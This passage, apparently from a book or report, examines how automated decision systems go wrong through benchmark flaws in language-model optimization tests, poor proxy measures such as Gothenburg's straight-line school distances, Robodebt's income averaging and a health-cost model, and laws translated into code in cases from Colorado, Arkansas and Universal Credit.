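| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 40.4% → 46.3% | 43.0% → 46.0% |
| OptMATH-32B | 2.6% → 17.9% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 56.2% → 31.0% | 34.0% → 34.0% |
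| SIRL-32B | 0.0% → 1.6% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 53.2% → 54.2% | 40.0% → 43.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.2, writing code directly, produced a feasible solution for 91.1% of the 190 problems but a correct one for only one problem (0.5%). Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 22.6% correct on its own and 31.1% with ReLoop. All of that gain came from writing out the mathematics before the code, and ReLoop's later checks and repairs added nothing by this strict measure. When the researchers accepted any cost within 1% of the reference, its score with ReLoop rose only to 35.3%, so most of the remaining errors were more than small numerical errors.

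Lian and colleagues describe several typical mistakes. The retailer may use a premium product to fill demand for the basic one, but in pilot tests with four leading language models, about 35% of attempts got the direction of substitution wrong. Another frequent mistake is reading the demand table one row too late, which shifts the whole season by a period. If the formulation does not set the initial stock of older goods to zero, the solver can assume unlimited free stock, and the total cost falls to nearly nothing.

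The test itself may have caused some of these failures. The prompts deliberately leave out boundary conditions, which seem to include the initial stock, so not every request is complete. A published sample prompt also tells the language model to divide each product's supply among the distribution centres in fixed proportions, whereas the printed reference model lets each centre order its own amount. If the researchers scored answers against the reference as printed, a program that followed the prompt exactly could fail. The very low scores are therefore good evidence that whether code runs is a poor guide to whether the model is correct, but weaker evidence of how often language models misread a complete request.

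Stronger language models have come out since these February 2026 results, so error rates on these problems may now be considerably lower.

### Errors in the reference answers

Even in the older collections, an optimization model marked wrong isn't always wrong, because some of the problems are faulty. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025) reports that at least 54.0% of the problems in IndustryOR are faulty, as are at least 26.4% of those in NL4Opt, a collection of simpler word problems. For MAMO, *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) cites faults in at least 23.7% of the complex problems and 8.13% of the easy ones.

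In *OptiMind* (2025), faculty members and doctoral students in operations research reviewed three test sets four times over a month. They concluded that 50% of the problems in IndustryOR, 51% in the complex part of MAMO and 41% in OptMATH needed correction or clarification. Some had wrong answers, missing data or no feasible solution, and in others it was unclear whether a variable had to be a whole number. After the clean-up, the same language model with the same method scored 70% to 90%, up from 40% to 60%.

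So a large part of what had looked like modelling error came from the test problems. Part of the improvement probably also came from filling gaps in the text, since a language model gets no credit when its guess about an ambiguous problem differs from the author's. The older scores mix such guesses with real errors on complete requests, and the two can't be separated afterwards.

Researchers have since cleaned the collections in different ways. *Solver-Informed RL* (2025) describes the errors as minor. It corrected the test sets and kept nearly all the problems, and *Beyond Verified Answers* (2026) uses those corrected releases. *OptiSkill* (2026) kept far fewer problems. *OptArgus* kept fewer still, partly because its experts also required a complete, validated model for each problem.

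| Version | IndustryOR problems | MAMO complex problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 211 |
| *Beyond Verified Answers* | 100 | 203 |
| *OptiSkill* | 42 | 111 |
| *OptArgus* | 10 | 36 |

Two papers can therefore report scores "on IndustryOR" that rest on quite different problems. Scoring rules differ too. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) accepts an answer if it matches the reference with either whole-number or fractional variables. This sensibly avoids penalizing a language model for unclear text, but it also accepts a program whose solution calls for 10.42 trucks.

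Faulty answers can also do harm when developers use them for training. *OptiMind* points out that a wrong reference answer rewards the language model for a wrong formulation, and that the training data accompanying these test sets have similar defects.

### Textbook problems and real requests

Correcting the answers doesn't make the problems realistic. *Not All Problems Are Best Modeled as MILP* (2026) describes MAMO's easy optimization problems as high-school level and its complex ones as undergraduate level. Such problems usually fit on a page and have only a few variables, while a real production or transport model may have hundreds of thousands.

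The problems in MIPLIB-NL are closer in size to real ones. The collection contains 223 industrial optimization models with between 1,000 and 1,000,000 variables, each with a description in ordinary language that experts wrote from the finished model. According to *Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026), language models specially trained for optimization solved between 0% and 5.5% of these problems, although they had scored well on small ones. The descriptions are still not real requests, because the experts could check them against the finished models to make sure that nothing was missing.

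Problem size alone seems to cause errors. In *OR-LLM-Bench*, Gao, Ge and colleagues generated artificial problems of increasing length with known solutions. Leading language models could usually work out a problem's general structure but had trouble matching large tables of numbers to the right variables. Beyond a certain length, they abruptly lost track of which variables belonged in which constraints, even though the text was well within their input limits. On one task, this happened to GPT-5 nano, a small model, at only about 2,000 tokens (very roughly 1,500 words), and its performance fell by more than half. A company that tests a system on a shortened version of its problem could easily miss this failure.

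*Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (October 2026) therefore warns that benchmark accuracy doesn't establish reliability in real use, and recommends verifying a generated model before using it. Verification is harder outside a benchmark because there is usually no reference answer. Zadorojniy and colleagues note that the true optimum is often unknown beforehand, and finding it is normally the reason for building the model. The health authority could check only the solver's status and whether the total cost was plausible, and the faulty clinic model returns a status and a plausible cost.

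## Measurable stand-ins for what officials meant

Even when a request is complete and the model has no reversed signs or missing constraints, the formula can still measure the wrong thing. This tends to happen when officials care about something that their data don't contain. A school authority wants children to attend a school near home, but its files hold only addresses. A hospital wants to find the patients who most need help, but the data it has for every patient are billing records. Somebody then picks a proxy from the data that usually rises and falls with the quantity that matters, and the program's decisions depend on that proxy alone.

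A proxy can be wrong for everyone and still do no harm. Let *T* be the quantity that officials care about, *P* the proxy, and *r* the ratio between them for a given person, so that

*P* = *r* × *T*

If *r* is the same for everyone, *P* and *T* put people in the same order, so a program that ranks people by *P* makes the same decisions as it would with *T*. If *r* varies, people with an unusually high or low ratio are ranked in the wrong place, and they are often an identifiable group, such as families who live across a river from a school. A strong overall correlation between *P* and *T* doesn't rule this out, because a small group can have large errors without changing the correlation much.

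### Near home in Gothenburg

Gothenburg first used a program to allocate school places in the spring of 2020. The Swedish Education Act requires municipalities to follow parents' wishes unless doing so would deny another child a place at a nearby school. A city that ranks children by distance must measure it along the walking or cycling route, as Charlotta Kronblad explains in a chapter of Vinge and Fjaestad's *Algorithmic Rule* (2025). Gothenburg's program used straight-line distance. Kronblad is a researcher who is also a parent of one of the pupils and sued the city over the program, but the city's auditors later confirmed the main points of this account.

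A large river runs through Gothenburg. In a city without obstacles, straight-line distance might have worked fairly well, since most walks would be longer than the straight line by a similar proportion. Suppose a school on the north bank has one place left, and the program has to choose between two children.

| Child | Home | Straight line to the school | Distance on foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa | North bank | 1.5 km | 1.8 km |
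| Nils | South bank | 1.0 km | 7.0 km |

Nils is nearer in a straight line, so he gets the place, even though his walk is 7 km. Elsa has to go elsewhere and may take a place that a third child needed. The program allocates all the places at once, so a wrong distance for one child can change the result for children whose own distances are right.

Parents found the decisions on the city's website on 30 April 2020. About a hundred children from Majorna, an area in the city centre, had been given school places on Lindholmen, which is close on the map but across the river. To get there, they would have to take a tram, a bus and a boat. Elsewhere in the city, some children got schools more than ten kilometres from home, while others lost places at schools they could see from the kitchen window.

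Gothenburg's statement of 20 May, *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (Göteborgs Stad, 2020), gives preliminary figures for the roughly 12,000 pupils involved. The share who got their first choice fell from 88% the year before to 78%, and the share who got none of their choices rose from 4% to 13%. The city cautioned that the two years are hard to compare because parents could now list five schools instead of three. But a longer list should make it easier to give a family one of its choices, so the change probably doesn't explain why more pupils got none. About 875 families had appealed, and about 2,500 had applied to change schools.

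The number of children the program misplaced depends on the standard used. The city offered to correct the placements of 450 children whose schools were more than eight kilometres away, its limit for the oldest pupils. *Tech seminar* (2022), the Stockholm School of Economics' announcement of a talk by Kronblad, puts the number at over 1,000, counting the children whom a lawful program would have placed elsewhere. The second standard is closer to what the law protects, since a child can lose a nearby place and still end up within the eight-kilometre limit. But it is harder to apply because it requires knowing what a lawful program would have decided.

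Measuring distance in a straight line doesn't explain everything that went wrong. According to Kronblad, the auditors also found incorrect addresses for some schools and too little regard for parents' preferences. Four children who lived metres apart received places at four different schools, which is hard to blame on the distance measure because their distances were nearly the same. Managers also changed their instructions while the work was under way, according to an outside review summarized in Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020). The distance measure is the most obvious explanation for the placements across the river, but nobody has worked out how much of the overall problem it caused.

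Headteachers and the software's developers had warned the school authority that the program calculated straight-line distances, but the authority ignored them and made only a few spot checks before it published the decisions. Parents realized within hours that something was wrong by phoning one another. By 20 May the authority had apologized and begun to correct placements that were too far from home, and in August it completed an internal review, which Göteborgs Stad's *Skolval 2020* (2020) announced. In March 2021, when the children were well into the school year, the city's auditors criticized the school board with an *anmärkning*, the most serious of their grades, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad* (2021). No court ever examined the program, and several hundred pupils spent all of lower secondary school in the schools it had wrongly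 assigned them.

### How to write down "near"

The City of Gothenburg's written rule, in its statement of 20 May 2020, correctly defined distance as the school route on foot or by bicycle, but that meaning was lost somewhere between the statement and the program.

The City of Stockholm's *Rules for decision on school placement* leave a programmer less room for interpretation. They measure distance along the pedestrian and cycle paths in the city traffic office's network, and explicitly exclude roads, public transport and straight lines. Naming the network tells the programmer which dataset to ask for, whereas someone with only coordinates and the phrase "walking distance" would have to improvise. Stockholm adopted these criteria in April 2022, so Gothenburg could not have copied them in 2020. Gothenburg's own guidance for the following school year, Göteborgs Stad's *Nu kan vårdnadshavare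 önska förskoleklass och grundskola för hösten 2021* (2021), also rules out straight lines.

Even accurate distances don't determine which child has the better claim to a school place. Stockholm illustrates its method with two children applying for the last place at a school.

| Child | To the school applied for | To the alternative school | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas | 700 m | 850 m | 150 m |
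| Alice | 500 m | 600 m | 100 m |

Alice lives nearer, so a rule of absolute proximity gives her the place. Stockholm uses relative proximity, which compares how much farther each child would have to go if refused. Under that rule Lucas gets the place, and the two children walk 1,300 metres in total, compared with 1,350 if Alice got it. Absolute proximity disadvantages children who live far from every school, because they lose each time to somebody closer. Gothenburg announced its change from absolute to relative proximity in Göteborgs Stad's *Nya regler för skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola* (2020).

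The two cities also define "near" differently. For years 7 to 9, it meant up to about eight kilometres in Gothenburg in 2020 and six under the new rules, while Stockholm's guideline is about four. A good map can correct a wrong distance, but a city still has to decide which limit to adopt.

### A year's pay in place of a fortnight's

Many Australian benefits depend on what the recipient earns each fortnight. The tax office's records come from employers and often give a single total for a much longer period. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared these records with what recipients had reported, to recover overpayments. Services Australia, the agency that pays the benefits, calls this the Income Compliance Program, but most Australians know it as Robodebt. If the figures differed and the recipient didn't explain why, the system divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights in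 the employment period the employer had indicated, and calculated a debt from those averages.

A simplified benefit shows what this does. Suppose the full rate is 500 a fortnight, the first 100 of earnings are exempt, and each further unit of earnings reduces the benefit by half a unit. For fortnightly earnings *x*, the reduction is then

*R*(*x*) = 0.5 × max(0, *x* − 100), up to a maximum of 500

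Mia earns 2,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and spends the next 13 fortnights on the full benefit, correctly reporting no earnings. Her employer reports 26,000 for the year but not the date she left. The system averages this over 26 fortnights, which gives 1,000 each, and calculates that her benefit should have been lower by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 450 a fortnight. Over her 13 fortnights on benefit, this produces a debt of 5,850, although she owes nothing.

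Averaging does not always produce a false debt. In the table, all three people reported their earnings honestly and received the right amount.

| Person | Correct reduction over the year | Reduction after averaging | False debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady worker: on benefit all year, earns 1,000 every fortnight | 11,700 | 11,700 | 0 |
| Mia: earns 2,000 in 13 fortnights, then 13 on benefit | 0 | 5,850 | 5,850 |
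| Occasional worker: on benefit all year, earns 200 in 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13 | 650 | 0 | none |

The steady worker's average equals their real fortnightly income, so the calculation is exact. The occasional worker's average falls to the exempt 100, so the error is in the opposite direction to Mia's. A programme that searches for overpayments will act on Mia's case and ignore the occasional worker's, so the errors don't cancel out.

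Income averaging therefore put people with uneven earnings at risk. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who reported to the official inquiry, argues this in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Many recipients don't work standard full-time hours. Students are especially exposed because the academic and tax years don't coincide, so a single tax year can combine months of study with months of paid work. Whiteford also found averaging completely inconsistent with the social security policies that governments had developed since the 1980s.

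The Gothenburg program lacked the walking distances, but Australia's agency already had the fortnightly figures recipients had reported, and it overrode them with an average. A gap between someone's reports and the tax records is a reasonable ground for asking questions, since some people do under-report. But the gap does not show in which fortnights the money came in, which the law's calculation depends on. The agency used this screening test as proof, turning the average into a debt whenever the recipient failed to explain the gap. Recipients then had to find payslips from jobs they might have left years before.

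The report *Accountability and justice* estimates that the programme raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people, often through private debt collectors, for almost $752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000 but doesn't explain how that number was reached. The statement came from the political opponents of the government that had run the programme.

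It took nearly five years to stop the averaging. Johan Hirschfeldt, in another chapter of Vinge and Fjaestad, writes that before the government decided on the programme, its own legal experts had advised that there was no legal basis for it. Employees who understood the system also gave warnings. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), but averaging continued until November 2019, when a Federal Court case established that it was unlawful. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, which will also have cancelled any genuine overpayments among them.

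Commissioner Catherine Holmes delivered the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) in July 2023, with 57 recommendations. It found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not follow the income rules of the Social Security Act. In the preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, Holmes calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". The error may have lasted so much longer than Gothenburg's partly because it was harder to see from outside. Parents could compare their children's schools in an evening, but each benefit recipient got a private demand about old earnings and had little way of knowing that thousands of others had the same problem.

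### Health need and health spending

Straight-line distance and average income were formulas someone wrote by hand. In a predictive model, the proxy is often the label, the quantity the model learns to predict from past records.

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing support and easier access to appointments. Places are limited, so health systems try to find the patients with the greatest health needs. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan examined a widely used commercial model for finding these patients. The model was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the coming year. At the hospital they studied, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified for the programme automatically,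 and other patients above the 55th were referred to their doctor to be considered for it.

Cost is an understandable choice because insurance records contain it for every patient, sick people generally cost more to treat than healthy ones, and a programme that prevents expensive emergencies can pay for itself. The model also predicted costs accurately. It did not use race as an input, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs.

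Black patients were sicker than white patients whom the model ranked the same. In records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, Black patients at the 97th percentile of the model's ranking had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, and white patients had 3.8. This gap arose because Black patients cost the health system about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions. They faced more obstacles to getting care and may have received less treatment when they saw a doctor. In terms of the ratio *r*, the same amount of illness produced less spending for Black patients, so the model ranked them too low.

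Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically for admission. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained models on the same records with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The company that sold the original model repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with equal scores. A new label that combined predicted cost with predicted health cut this excess to 7,758, a reduction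 of 84%.

The number of chronic conditions is a proxy too. It includes only diagnosed illnesses, so people who seldom see a doctor appear healthier than they are. Obermeyer and colleagues also compared laboratory and clinical measurements, such as blood sugar and blood pressure, and again found Black patients sicker at the same score, so their result probably doesn't come from how they counted illnesses. A harder problem is that the sickest patients aren't always the ones extra nursing would help most. To get the most benefit from its limited places, a hospital would need to estimate the programme's effect on each patient, which neither costs nor diagnoses measure.

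No patient could have discovered the error, because each knew at most whether the hospital had offered them a place. Outside researchers found it because they obtained the scores together with the health records, which outsiders can seldom do with a commercial product. They published their findings in October 2019, about six years after the earliest records they used.

### Five years of benefit from a liver

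Since March 2018, the United Kingdom has offered most livers from brain-dead donors to the adult on the waiting list with the highest Transplant Benefit Score. The aim is to give each liver to the person who will gain the most life from it. One statistical model predicts how long a patient will survive on the waiting list, another predicts how long the same patient would survive with the offered liver, and the score is the difference. Both predictions cover only the next five years.

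An invented pair of patients shows what the limit does. For simplicity, each has a known number of years to live.

| Patient | Years without a transplant | Years with a transplant | Full gain | Gain within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3 | 40 | 37 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Aged 65 | 1 | 12 | 11 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

The younger patient would gain 37 years and the older one 11. But the score counts at most five years of life after the operation, so it depends mostly on how soon each patient would die without the operation. Younger patients tend to survive longer on the waiting list, and the decades they might gain beyond those five years don't count.

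Attia, Webb and colleagues modelled the score in *Effect of Recipient Age on Prioritisation for Liver Transplantation in the UK* (2024) and found that it prioritised older patients. The *Financial Times* had brought the issue to wider attention in November 2023, more than five years after the scheme began.

The scheme has a serious defence, however. In *Transplant Benefit-Based Offering of Deceased Donor Livers in the United Kingdom* (2024), Allen, Taylor and colleagues, some of whom helped design the scheme, describe how they chose the score by simulating several allocation rules on past patients and comparing deaths on the waiting list and years of life. They report that in the scheme's first two years, fewer patients died while waiting than before, and patients survived longer after joining the list. Before-and-after figures can't rule out other causes, such as better treatment, but these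 figures measure the outcome the scheme was supposed to improve. They are also averages over all patients, so they could improve even if younger patients did worse.

The short horizon also has advantages. Predictions for the next few years rest on many recent patients, while 30-year predictions rest on operations from a generation ago. In the example, the 65-year-old has one year left and the 30-year-old has three, so treating the older patient first saves both if another suitable liver arrives in the second year. This argument fails if new older patients keep joining the list ahead of the younger one, or if the younger one becomes too ill for surgery while waiting. A longer horizon would shift livers towards the young, and with no limit, a 30-year-old who could safely wait would usually go ahead of a 65-year-old who could not.

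### Testing a proxy before using it

Social scientists have long studied quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or poverty. They call such a quantity a construct, and a measure has construct validity if, roughly, it captures what it is supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach apply this approach to computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They argue that many harms that people blame on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its measure, citing the health-cost model as one example.

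Their framework divides validity into several parts, some of which an agency could check before it makes any decisions. Face validity means that the measure looks plausible. It is the weakest test, since straight-line distance and medical cost both pass it. Content validity means that the measure covers every part of the construct. A transplant benefit score that leaves out all life after the fifth year clearly fails this test. Convergent validity means that the measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. Gothenburg could have compared straight-line distances with walking routes for a sample of addresses on each side of the river, and Australia could have compared averaged incomes with payslips for recipients who had kept them.

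A test of predictive validity has to use an outcome close to the construct, such as later illness, and has to look at groups separately. The health-cost model predicted future costs well for both groups, so an agency that tested it only against costs would have found nothing wrong. Jacobs and Wallach also include consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using the measure. A measure that was adequate for research may no longer be so once a claimant's income depends on it or a learning agent starts to maximize it.

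An official might reply that this sets an impossible standard, because every rule an office can administer relies on some proxy. A minimum voting age stands in for political maturity, and a speed limit for safe driving. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that any rule, judged by its purpose, will cover some cases it should not and miss some that it should. In the terms used here, it will be too strict for some people and too loose for others. Officials accept these errors because deciding each case on its merits is slow and gives them power they may use badly.

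Some evidence from Gothenburg supports this reply. Göteborgs Stad reported that the outside review found parents, managers and politicians had all put improper pressure on individual caseworkers over school placements, though none of the placements it sampled was wrong for that reason. A fixed distance rule protects caseworkers from such pressure. But the same concern also helped the error spread. According to Kronblad, the auditors found that the school authority had not reviewed the decisions before sending them out, partly because it feared staff would be tempted to change them. It could have checked the distances for a sample of children without letting anyone alter a placement by hand.

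The need for some proxy is also a poor defence of a particular one when a better one is available. Gothenburg measured every distance along the school route the very next year. The developer of the health-cost model got most of its improvement from data it already had. Using payslips would have taken more of Australian staff's and recipients' time, and the government might reasonably have checked fewer people as a result, but it would have been checking the quantity named in the law. The need for a proxy is the strongest defence in the case of the liver score. Better data could make a longer forecast more reliable, but someone would still have to decide how many of a young patient's later years should count against an older patient's next one.

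## Laws and policies written as program code

A program can go wrong even when the law names the right quantity and the data contain it, because a programmer still has to decide how the rule applies. Speed limits seem to carry the least risk of this, since a program would need only the driver's speed and the limit. Speeding is a strict liability offence, as Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* explains, so the driver's reasons don't matter.

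For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog, Nelson and Conti recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and had 52 programmers, working separately, write programs that issued mock tickets from the data. The programmers had no legal training. Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*, describes them as computer science students who had to enforce a limit of 55 miles an hour. The researchers told one group to follow the letter of the law and another to follow its intent, and gave a third group a detailed software design that had gone through legal review.

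The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The reviewed design reduced this variation in the third group but didn't eliminate it.

### Ninety tickets or none

The researchers describe some of the choices behind these numbers in Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). A programmer had to decide whether each reading above the limit was a separate offence or consecutive readings counted as one, and whether speeding for longer made the offence worse.

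In a hypothetical drive, the speed limit is 55 miles an hour, and a sensor records the car's speed every second. The car drives at 57 for 40 seconds, slows to 54 for 2 seconds, and then drives at 58 for 30 seconds. Later it drives at 63 for 20 seconds.

| Rule in the program | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for each reading above the limit | 90 |
| One for each unbroken stretch above the limit | 3 |
| The same, but ignoring dips shorter than 5 seconds | 2 |
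| One for each stretch more than 5 miles an hour over | 1 |
| One for each stretch more than 10 miles an hour over | 0 |

Police officers at the roadside settle questions about how traffic laws apply, and they seldom write down the answers. An officer with a speed gun takes one reading and writes one ticket, so nobody needed a rule for how many offences to count in a minute of speeding. When a sensor replaces the officer, the programmer has to supply that rule.

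The highest ticket counts are the easiest to notice, because a driver who got 90 tickets for one trip would complain. A tolerance of 5 miles an hour would attract less attention, although it effectively raises the limit to 60 miles an hour.

### From statute to code

*Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language for legal rules, describes how French agencies turn statutes into code. Lawyers in the legal department write a detailed description of the law in ordinary language. Programmers in the IT department then write code from that description, often without consulting the statute. If the lawyers leave something out or word it ambiguously, the programmers are unlikely to notice.

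In *Technological Due Process*, a study of automated decisions by American agencies, Citron (2008) explains why meaning changes when programmers turn policy into code. Programmers seldom know much about benefits policy, and agencies often hire the same firms for many different programmes. Code is also better suited to questions with yes-or-no answers, while policy often requires an official to weigh several factors together.

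Some of what gets lost is officials' ability to decide case by case. In 2005, Florida's online benefits form made applicants pick their status from a menu that had no option for a relative applying on behalf of a child, although state law allowed such applications. A clerk with a paper form could have written a note in the margin, but the online form was the only way to apply, and staff could not override it.

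Programmers may also leave out exceptions. American law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. Citron warns that a programmer might be tempted to code only the three-month limit. Such a program would be too strict, but test cases without exceptions would not reveal the problem.

When a statute doesn't specify how to do a calculation, the method chosen can decide a case. Suppose a benefit is available to people with a monthly income of up to 1,000, and an applicant earns 230.85 a week. A year has 52 weeks and 12 months, so the monthly income is 230.85 × 52 ÷ 12 = 1,000.35, which is over the limit. If the programmer rounds the number of weeks in a month to 4.33, the result is 999.58 and the applicant qualifies. Either method is reasonable, but whoever is responsible for the policy should choose between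 them, and a programmer may do so without telling anyone.

Correct code can become wrong when the law changes. Citron reports that agencies routinely add new rules late, and that even the federal Social Security Administration had trouble keeping its systems up to date. Until a programmer updates the code, the system keeps applying the old law.

### Colorado's benefits system

Citron's main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which from September 2004 decided claims for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits. A private company, EDS, built the software, and state programmers entered the benefit rules in its tables. By April 2007, they had entered more than 900 incorrect rules. Citron's evidence comes largely from the notes the state issued when it corrected the tables.

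| What the system did | What the law provided | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Applied income and asset limits to Medicaid patients with breast or cervical cancer | No such limits | Too strict |
| Refused Medicaid to pregnant women who were "not in an approved facility" | No such condition | Too strict |
| Rejected telephone bills as an expense in food stamp claims | Telephone charges count as an expense | Too strict |
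| Gave food stamps to college students who worked less than 20 hours a week | Students had to work 20 hours | Too loose |

The system made as many as 11,000 errors a month. In samples that the state auditor checked, 72% of food stamp applications and 41% of Medicaid cases had at least one error, though not necessarily one caused by a wrong rule. Because of the errors, the federal government demanded almost $11 million from Colorado for food stamps that the state should not have paid out.

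Colorado had piloted the system for only 20 days in a few counties, and EDS did not test whether the rules matched the policy. Staff were supposed to be a safeguard, since they reviewed each result and issued the final decision. Citron argues that people tend to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it.

This explains only part of what happened in Colorado, because the staff knew about many of the errors. They entered fictitious data to make the system produce the right result, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around its faults. Like the Gap managers who rewrote their schedules by hand, these workers could fix individual cases, but the rule stayed the same for everyone else. The *Denver Post* reported the problem affecting cancer patients in May 2005, but the state did not correct it until March 2007.

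Citron calls Colorado a worst case, but adds that less dramatic errors may be more dangerous because nobody finds them. Other states had similar problems. A 2007 audit of the Texas system tested only six food stamp cases and found wrong decisions in four. In California, according to a class action, a system cancelled Medicaid for more than 5,000 people because they had not gone through a yearly review. Neither state nor federal law required that review.

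### Home-care hours in Arkansas

The errors in Colorado mostly affected whether people qualified, while in Arkansas a program set how many hours of help disabled people got at home with things like washing, dressing and getting out of bed. Assessors used to interview each person and decide on the hours themselves. In January 2016, the state began calculating the hours with a method called Resource Utilization Groups, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. The method sorts people into groups based on their answers in an assessment, and the group determines the hours.

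In *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, Lecher (2018) reports that care for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Lecher also reports two errors in the software. The company that installed it had used a version of the formula that did not account for diabetes-related problems. The code also mishandled cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few.

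Nothing suggests that anyone meant to penalize these conditions. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), which draws on testimony from the Arkansas litigation, attributes wrong rules in benefit systems more often to mistakes or inattention than to intent. But a person whose hours fell could not tell from the result whether the formula had worked as designed or the code had left out a diagnosis.

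Even with correct code, the formula could still give someone fewer hours than a nurse would have, so fixing the code would not have resolved the whole dispute. In May 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the formula because it had not given the public adequate notice of the rules that introduced the formula. State officials then asked whether they could award hours without it. A federal official replied that Arkansas could not let nurses use discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The federal government had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool.

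That requirement is reasonable because two people with the same needs should get the same hours whichever nurse visits them. But a need the assessment does not record can no longer affect the result. A simpler formula does not necessarily treat people better. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, written by lawyers who had fought the first system, reports that the system's simpler replacement classified 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care.

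### Two paydays in one month

Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, shows how a program can follow a regulation exactly and still defeat its purpose. The benefit falls by a fixed percentage of a claimant's earnings, called the taper. For parents and people whose health limits their ability to work, the taper applies only to earnings above a certain amount, called the work allowance.

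The program calculates all this for monthly assessment periods, which start on the day of the month the person claimed. It counts the wages that arrive within each period. Many employers pay on the last day of the month, or on the last working day before it if that is a weekend or bank holiday. If a claimant's period starts on the last day of the month, an early payment falls into the previous period, which may already contain a month's wages.

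In a simplified case, a claimant earns 1,200 a month, the work allowance is 300, the taper is 55%, and the benefit before any reduction is 1,300.

| Paydays | Benefit for the first period | Benefit for the second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each period | 1,300 − 0.55 × (1,200 − 300) = 805 | 805 | 1,610 |
| Two in the first, none in the second | 1,300 − 0.55 × (2,400 − 300) = 145 | 1,300 | 1,445 |

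The claimant earns the same in both cases but receives 165 less in benefit in the second, which is 55% of the allowance that went unused in the period without pay. The benefit also swings from 145 to 1,300, which makes it hard to pay the same rent each month.

Four single mothers challenged this in court. One of them, Danielle Johnson, worked in a school canteen for £472 a month. The Court of Appeal's judgment, *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020), includes a calendar for a claimant with Johnson's assessment period and a payday on the last day of the month. In 2018, four of the twelve periods contained no payday. The allowance was then £192 and the taper 63%, so the claimant lost about £121 in each of these periods, or £484 over the year. Johnson told the court that losing £500 a year was a huge amount for her and her daughter.

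The irregular payments also worked against the government's aim of encouraging people to work. Another claimant, Claire Woods, was reluctant to accept a promotion because receiving the higher wage twice in one assessment period would have ended her benefit for that period. She later took jobs as a secretary and a waitress, partly because their paydays did not clash with her assessment period. Possibly 85,000 claimants had the same problem.

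A lower court had held that the department could move a payment to the month it belonged to, because the regulation required the calculation to be "based on" the wages received. The Court of Appeal reluctantly disagreed. It held that the regulation was meant for automatic calculation, and that a looser reading would force officials to examine bonuses, commissions and irregular payments one by one. But it also held that the government had acted irrationally by not making an exception for regular monthly salaries.

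The programmers had therefore not misread the regulation. In *Fatally upsetting the computer*, Meers nevertheless attributes the problem to the design of the computer system. Both accounts can be true, because the government had written the regulation so that a computer could apply it. Citron had warned in 2008 that agencies might come to prefer rules that are easy to code.

Documents in the case suggest that nobody thought of the problem in time. Slides from a planning workshop in January 2012 noted that weekends and bank holidays would move the dates of the government's own benefit payments, but did not mention that they would also move paydays. After the workshop, the minister wanted to let monthly-paid claimants align their assessment periods with their paydays, but the department later dropped the idea. The court found no evidence that anyone had told the minister about wages arriving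 early.

The department argued that a system for millions of people needs simple rules, and that any such rule will produce hard cases. One official put the minimum cost of a change at about £7.35 million, and another said that rebuilding the calculator would cost many hundreds of millions. Correcting a case by hand would take an hour and a half. Lady Justice Rose was not persuaded, because the regulations already contained several special exceptions and the dates of weekends and bank holidays are known years ahead. She thought a program could recognize two similar wages in such a period and move the second wage to the next period.

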